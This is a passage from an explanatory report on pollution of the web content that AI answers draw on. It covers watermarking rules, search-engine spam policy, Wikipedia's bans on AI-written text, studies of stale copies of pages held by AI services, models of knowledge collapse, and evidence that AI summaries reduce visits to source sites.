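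Anthropic began marking Claude's output worldwide in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*). OpenAI instead chose to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU and let developers who build on its models opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). A content farm outside the EU could therefore use OpenAI's models to generate unmarked pages that people in the EU later find.

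By 18 November, 103 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the part of the code for AI suppliers. The list from the European Commission (2026) doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. The Act still applies to companies that haven't signed if people in the EU use their systems' output. Open-weight models are harder to cover, because the duty applies to finished systems, not to the models inside them. The guidelines only encourage the makers of such models to add marks, and someone who runs a downloaded model to produce spam has no reason to add any.

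The rules also have exemptions. Machine translation and grammar correction need no mark, so the Pravda network, which mostly republishes and translates other people's propaganda, could carry on with little change. Publishers must visibly label machine-written text only if it informs the public about matters of public interest, and they need not do so if a qualified person has checked its facts and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A machine-written product description needs no visible label unless it makes claims about health, safety or sustainability, which exempts much of the text that marketers write for chatbots.

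China's labelling rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, and require more of the platforms that carry the content. AI services must add a visible notice and a hidden label, and platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content that is or may be AI-generated. The broadcast about the nonexistent Apollo-9 fitness tracker came six months later, so the rules hadn't stopped fake reviews from reaching chatbots.

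Consumer law deals more directly with the harm, because it forbids deception whether a person or a model wrote the text. The EU bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule against fake reviews, including machine-written ones. The rule also bars companies from presenting review sites they control as independent, which would cover a weedkiller company's supposedly neutral "best weedkiller" site. Regulators still have to identify the company behind the site and be able to take legal action against it.

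### Removal by search engines and communities

Google's spam policy bans "scaled content abuse", making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users. The ban applies however the pages were made, so a page isn't suspect just because a machine wrote it. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policy also covers attempts to manipulate its AI answers. This extended existing rules and added no new ones, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

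A wider rule may not reduce spam. Google finished rolling out a spam update in June, but that alone doesn't show whether its AI answers improved. Bevendorff and colleagues found that earlier updates reduced spam in product reviews, but mostly for a short time. Google's decisions also don't remove a page from the indexes that other AI search services use.

Planted posts on respected sites are a particular problem because Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site. Google has a policy against outsiders who publish on a site mainly to exploit its ranking, but ordinary forums and comment sections don't break it. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't penalize violations of the policy but may rank the outsiders' pages separately from the rest of the site.

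Communities can remove pages at the source. On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with some exceptions (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). Their earlier rule covered only new articles written from scratch. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). German Wikipedia had voted 208 to 108 in February for a stricter ban that also covers discussion pages. Repeat offenders there can lose their accounts permanently (The Decoder, *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026).

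These rules could have a large effect on AI answers because chatbots cite Wikipedia so often. But volunteers have to enforce them, and reports about language models were already overwhelming editors before English Wikipedia's ban. Someone who carefully edits a model's draft may never be caught, though readers lose little if the facts and sources are sound. Articles with invented references are a greater danger, and editors can check those references without knowing who wrote the article.

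Other sites limit submissions for similar reasons. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT's answers within a week of the chatbot's release because so many were plausible but wrong. In October 2025, the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers that hadn't passed peer review, after receiving a large number of machine-written ones. That rule also delays honest researchers, and it wouldn't have stopped the bixonimania preprints, because they were presented as original medical studies.

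### How long a removed page lives on

Besides the copies on other websites, AI companies keep their own copies of the pages they fetch. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how long those copies last. They published test pages containing codes that no model could guess, then gave AI services the address of each page and asked about it. They then changed the page and asked again. They could tell from the codes which version an answer came from, and from the server's log whether the service had fetched the page again.

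OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could give outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the new version of a page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still used the old one. All three services also reused pages fetched for one customer to answer others, so a single fetch could spread an old error to many people.

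The team found similar delays on pages it didn't control. It repeatedly asked about public pages that show a constantly rising number, such as a blockchain's latest block number. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

These tests covered only changed pages, so they don't show how long a service keeps a deleted page. They also gave the service an address, which skipped the search step. When a person asks an ordinary question, the search index may also return an old version, which could add to the delay.

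| Where a false claim can survive | Evidence of how long | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's stored copy | About 30 minutes to a day or more after a page changes | The AI company |
| An AI search service's results | Doubao still cited an invented concept four days after Liu and colleagues deleted their posts | The search service |
| Rewrites on other sites | Chatbots still described the invented "Perspective" update months later | Each site's owner |
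| A published paper | Cureus retracted its bixonimania paper only after Nature asked about it | The journal |
| A model's training | Until somebody retrains or replaces the model | The model's developer |

The same delays hold up corrections. A web page can carry an instruction not to store it, but OpenAI's and xAI's services ignored this in Chen and colleagues' tests. Anthropic's began to follow it on the team's own pages in mid-October, though not consistently on a public page. A service could also check whether a page has changed before reusing its copy, which takes much less data than fetching the whole page, but the team never saw any of the three do this.

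Pages removed by mistake could take similarly long to reappear after they are restored. When the team made a page fail and then repaired it, Anthropic's service didn't fetch it again during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours, and kept showing users that the page was broken.

### Who gets paid

Liu and colleagues paid their GEO seller roughly $1 a post. At that price, a campaign for a product that earns $50 per sale breaks even with one sale for every 50 posts. If a filter blocks nine posts in ten, the campaign needs one sale for every five posts that get through. That would ruin many campaigns, but a scam shop that makes $500 from each victim would still break even with one victim for every 50 posts that get through.

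Honest publishers, by contrast, do expensive work and get few readers from AI answers. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. One remedy is to charge AI companies for each page they fetch. But a service that stores a page can use it in 500 answers while paying for one fetch. The publisher's records include only that fetch, so basing payment on use would require the AI company's records or an auditor with access to them.

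Charging also requires a way to refuse access. Websites traditionally use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Anthropic's service checked this file in the tests, but OpenAI's never did, and the team saw no sign that xAI's did either. OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a person's question triggers the visit. Publishers who succeed in blocking AI services can make the corpus worse for everyone else, because spammers and propagandists leave their own pages open.

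Payment can attract pollution too. If AI companies paid every site they fetched from, a content farm would earn money whenever its pages were fetched. Licensing deals avoid this by paying only chosen publishers, usually large ones, so a gardener with a good website is unlikely to be offered one. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns.

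Old archives are a cheaper source of human writing. Pages saved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain very little machine-written text, and nobody can add new spam to a preserved copy. They are useful for history and other subjects that change slowly, and for checking whether a supposedly old claim existed before 2022. But they contain plenty of human errors and don't cover anything newer.

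### Small publishers, gatekeepers and cheats

Labelling could burden the sites with the fewest resources. Under the EU rules, a one-person local news site that uses a model to summarise council meetings must either label the summaries or have someone with relevant expertise check their substance. But the rule doesn't apply to articles people write themselves, and adding a label takes little effort. The larger risk is in search rankings. If search engines ranked labelled pages lower, honest sites that followed the rules would lose readers. If they ranked signed pages higher, so would honest sites that couldn't manage the signing technology, though search engines could avoid this by treating a missing signature as neutral.

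A second objection is that removal gives a few companies and governments power over what counts as credible. Rules about conduct, such as a ban on making thousands of pages to manipulate rankings, are less dangerous than rules about which claims are true, but somebody still has to judge a publisher's purpose. Google lets site owners appeal against a penalty under its policy on third-party pages, and in some cases take the dispute to mediation. An appeal helps only if the owner learns of the decision, and a small site may lose most of its income while the owner waits for the result.

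People who mean harm will strip marks, use unmarked models and register new domains, so marks are not a reliable way to catch propagandists or fraudsters. They can still catch careless content farms, which publish in bulk and may not bother to edit. Signatures can help against impostors, because a scammer who invents a helpline number can't sign it with the real company's key. This would work only if the company had signed its own contact details and the AI system checked the signature before giving out the number.

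## What happens to the knowledge people share?

A wrong AI answer mainly harms the person who acts on it, but retrieval pollution can also affect people who never asked the question. Many users can pick up the same mistake at once, unusual ideas can stop circulating, and the websites that AI answers draw on can lose the readers and volunteers who keep them going. Researchers have measured the loss of readers, but most of the evidence on shared mistakes and lost ideas is theoretical.

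### When many people make the same mistake

People learn most of what they know from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. Someone who doubts a claim usually looks for a second source. That source is useful only if its author reached the answer in a different way, and so could have avoided any mistake in the first.

Suppose five sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and a reader goes with the majority. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

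10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = about 84%

There are 10 ways to choose which three of the five sources are right, and 5 ways to choose which four are. If all five copy one source, the majority is right only when that source is, which is 70% of the time.

| Five sources | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All independent | 84% |
| Two share an origin, three are independent | 78% |
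| Three share an origin, two are independent | 70% |
| All share an origin | 70% |

Once three of the five sources share an origin, they form a majority, so the two independent sources no longer help. A reader who can't see the copying will also be too confident when all five agree.

Asking a neighbour won't catch a chatbot's mistake if the neighbour's chatbot fetched the same page. Imagine 1,000 gardeners who use separate sources, each wrong on 10% of questions. On any question, about 100 gardeners are wrong and the other 900 could correct them. If they all rely on one source with the same accuracy, they are all wrong on the same 10% of questions. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the source is wrong, no gardener has the right answer to correct the others.

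One advantage of a common source is that correcting it can correct everyone. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off in a mathematical model where an AI system learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Replacing several specialised systems with a single global one made learning worse on at least one subject. A system that updated slowly enough could improve learning across a wide range of conditions, but one that updated too quickly could not do so reliably. Nobody has measured how often real AI users make the same mistakes.

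Wikipedia had a version of this problem, which its editors call circular reporting, long before chatbots. In 2008 an American student added a joke to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, claiming that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. The New Yorker later reported that newspapers had picked up the name and that the Wikipedia article had then cited one of them as its source. Bixonimania gained similar support when a medical journal published a paper that treated it as real. Anyone could trace the aardvark name to a single edit because Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, but a chatbot's answer usually leaves no public record.

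### Cheap answers and rare ideas

Shared knowledge can become narrower without becoming less accurate, as the answers did in *RAG Collapse*. People could prevent this by looking elsewhere, and *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) uses a simulation to examine when they would.

The simulation represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people choose to learn the traditional way, learn from AI, or not learn. Traditional learning, such as reading in an archive, picks a random point from the whole curve. AI costs less but picks only from the middle. Public knowledge is a second curve, fitted to the 100 most recent points, whoever found them. People earn more when their point brings the public curve closer to the true one, so rare ideas become more valuable as others neglect them. People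 gradually learn this from the results of earlier rounds.

Peterson measured the gap between the two curves on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The gap was 0.09 when AI cost as much as traditional learning, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. Peterson describes the last result as 3.2 times further from the truth, although 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much AI leaves out. The main version cuts the curve off at 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which excludes more than 40% of it. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, which excludes only about 5%, AI did little harm.

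The continued decline also depends on generations replacing each other. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes the public curve contains all there is to know, and the AI's range shrinks to match. Without this step, rare ideas become scarcer, but the narrowing doesn't get worse over time. Peterson suggests that layers of AI could have the same effect much faster than human generations, for instance when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited Wikipedia pages.

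We don't yet know whether real AI systems leave out that much. Peterson asked two small language models to list 20 languages, 100 times each. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although sign languages have about 72 million users and Italian about 68 million speakers. Those models are now old, and people can still learn about sign languages by asking about them directly. Aral and colleagues found that AI search links less often to little-visited sites. This also suggests that AI systems leave some knowledge out, but it doesn't show a loss close to 40%.

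*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that similar AI outputs become a problem when many people depend on a few systems. What those systems mention can influence which issues the public considers important, and a few companies gain much of the power to decide what people hear about.

### When good advice discourages learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes an economic model in which AI damages shared knowledge by giving good advice, even if nobody publishes a false page.

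A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and facts about the particular patient. In the model, the facts about the patient are useless without the general knowledge. Working through a hard case teaches the doctor about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. The doctor does all the work, but almost all the benefit of that added knowledge goes to other people. If AI gives good advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to do this work, and less new knowledge reaches everyone else.

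Meanwhile, the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. In simplified notation, the model tracks the stock of general knowledge like this:

1 / next stock = 1 / (current stock + new learning) + change in the world

The stock measures how precisely people understand the world. In an example with invented numbers, the stock is 4, new learning is 1 and the change in the world is 0.05. The right-hand side is then 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, or 1/4, so the stock stays at 4. If AI halves new learning to 0.5, the stock falls to about 3.7 in the next period and eventually settles near 2.9. In the full model it falls further, because advice about a particular case is less useful to people with little general knowledge, so they make even less effort.

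The collapse of general knowledge is a stable outcome only if people cut their effort by more than 4% when the reward for it falls by 1%. In that case, sufficiently accurate AI drives general knowledge to zero from any starting point, while less accurate AI does so only if people start with too little. If people cut their effort less sharply, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge but doesn't make collapse a stable outcome. In both cases, people benefit at first as AI gets more accurate, but eventually the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain.

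The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises the proposed remedy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help. These are easier to put into practice than deliberately making AI less accurate.

Nobody has measured whether real effort is above or below the 4% threshold. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, criticise social media posts that present the model as mathematical proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. They add that people may spend the time AI saves them on harder problems, and so add more to shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves note that professional standards, such as years of compulsory medical training, make effort less responsive. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects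 that the model has no overlapping generations, so it has no older people to pass on what they know.

In their basic model, Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that AI discovers nothing general by itself. When they let AI add some discoveries of its own, knowledge no longer fell to zero, although better advice still reduced it. AI already makes such discoveries in mathematics, where software can check a proof. But AI probably couldn't learn what happened at last night's council meeting unless somebody attended or recorded it.

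*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) connects the problem to Rogers' paradox, a puzzle from anthropology. Copying others takes less effort than learning first-hand, but copied knowledge goes out of date. Copiers do well while they are rare. As they spread, fewer people check the facts for themselves, until copiers do no better than people who learn first-hand. The population then does no better on average than if nobody could copy. One solution is for people to copy first, then investigate when an answer doesn't work.

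### Fewer visits to the sources

Sites such as Wikipedia make search engines more useful, and search engines have traditionally sent them readers in return. Mitra and colleagues discuss what the researcher Dario Taraborelli called the "paradox of reuse", in which a search page displays a site's content so well that people no longer visit the site.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They also stopped browsing more often after seeing an overview (26% versus 16%). The difference remained after the team adjusted for query wording and individual habits, but an observational study can't prove that the overviews caused it.

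A randomised experiment provides much stronger evidence. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) studied 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension, which removed AI Overviews from Google's pages for one randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for the group without overviews. The number of searches didn't change, so websites lost visits overall.

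In later results from the same experiment, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%. Links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks. People who clicked through stayed about as long as those in the other group, which goes against Google's claim that the remaining visits are higher quality. Participants who saw overviews didn't find searching any easier or better. All participants used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the results may not apply to phones.

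A search without a click can still be a success, for example when someone only wants the date of an election. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes one test in which clicks rose while the estimated rate of successful searches without a click fell, and another in which the opposite happened. But search engines also use clicks to learn which pages help people. Mitra and colleagues predict that search results could get worse as search engines lose this feedback.

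According to the Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views of Wikipedia were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains that the drop became visible only after the foundation found that a surge of visits from Brazil came from bots disguised as people. A comparison between two years can't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

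Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, made that separation by comparing the same articles in different languages. Google turned on AI Overviews for all American users in May 2024 but didn't begin doing so in the European Union until 2025. Among about 500,000 articles with both English and German versions, average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% in English and 10.8% in German between the months before the launch and the rest of 2024. The English versions therefore kept 84.3% of their visits and the German ones 89.2%:

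0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945, or a fall of about 5.5% relative to German

A comparison with French gave a fall of 4.8%. About two-thirds of the drop in English also occurred in German, where AI Overviews can't explain it, and some of that shared drop may be seasonal. The effect on searches that showed an overview was probably larger than 5.5%, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and many searches there produced no overview. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google disputes the study's measure of search visits.

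### Have contributions fallen too?

The Wikimedia Foundation warns in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer readers could mean fewer volunteers and donors. The evidence for this is still limited. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe an earlier study in which Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles after the chatbot's release. The study found weaker evidence of reduced editing.

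The evidence is better for the programmers' site Stack Overflow. In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where people had less access to the chatbot or less use for it. This comparison helps separate ChatGPT's effect from the site's earlier decline. The researchers found no sign in users' votes that the remaining posts were worse, but experienced programmers had cut back about as much as beginners.

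Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may still be solving the same problems, but in private chats. This matters more to the next person who has the problem than to the person solving it now, because other people can't search for or correct a solution in someone's chat history.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. Google's summaries cite Reddit unusually often, which might explain why Reddit benefited while Wikipedia lost visits. More activity doesn't necessarily mean better information, though, since marketers also post on Reddit to influence AI answers.

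Commercial publishers report the largest losses, but it is harder to tell how much AI contributed. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews didn't reach all American users until two years into that period, so they can't account for the whole fall. The travel blog The Planet D lost half its traffic in 2024, soon after AI Overviews launched. Journalists noticed these cases because the losses were severe, so they don't show what happened to a typical publisher.

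### Do people check the sources?

Citations could limit shared mistakes if people opened them, but Google users rarely do. Chapekis and colleagues found a 1% click rate for links in AI summaries, but they checked only the first three sources in each summary, so the true rate may be slightly higher.

Experiments suggest that citations make people trust an answer even when the citations are bad. Yifan Ding and colleagues reported in 2025 that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. In a large experiment with Americans that year, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral found that links raised trust in AI search even when the links were wrong or invented. Participants in such studies have little at stake, so they may check less carefully than someone with a worrying symptom would.

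Mitra and colleagues worry that people who get used to neat summaries will become worse at judging sources. No study has followed people for several years to test this. Kallel and El Louadi discuss a related experiment in which most people who wrote essays with a language model couldn't quote from them afterwards. They call it weak evidence because the study was small and short and tested writing rather than searching.

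### The case for optimism

AI can also correct mistakes that many people share. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot answered from its training without searching the web, so it couldn't retrieve polluted pages during the conversation. In NPR and NewsGuard's comparison, chatbots left foreign falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did.

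Editors can use AI to find weak sources. In 2023 Fabio Petroni and colleagues described a system that checks whether the sources cited on Wikipedia support the text and suggests better ones. They asked people to compare the existing source with the system's suggestion for the 10% of citations that the system rated least likely to support their claims. People who had a preference chose the suggestion about 70% of the time. Such tools could reduce circular reporting if editors check that the new source is independent of the old one.

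AI also gives many people access to knowledge they couldn't easily use before. Someone who reads only Portuguese can ask about a Japanese gardening manual, and a patient can ask for a plain explanation of a medical paper. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which AI helped customer-support workers solve problems faster, and the least experienced workers gained the most. If AI passes on what experts know, it does some of the knowledge pooling that always helps in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. These benefits don't require a perfectly clean web. However, people who ask in languages such as Hindi still get less accurate answers.

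People have long worried about new ways of sharing knowledge. Peterson mentions a discussion in Plato's *Phaedrus* about whether writing would harm memory and wisdom. In the twelfth century, the Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te complained that the spread of books had made scholars stop memorising and comparing texts, so they repeated errors. Yeh may have been right about the errors, but books also gave far more people something to read, and scholars later developed better ways of comparing editions.

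The closest precedent is Google News, which some publishers accused of taking their readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that traffic to Spanish publishers fell when Google News became unavailable in Spain, so the service had been sending them more readers than it took. But Google News users had to click a headline to read the story, whereas an AI Overview can answer a question on the search page. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced visits to other sites.
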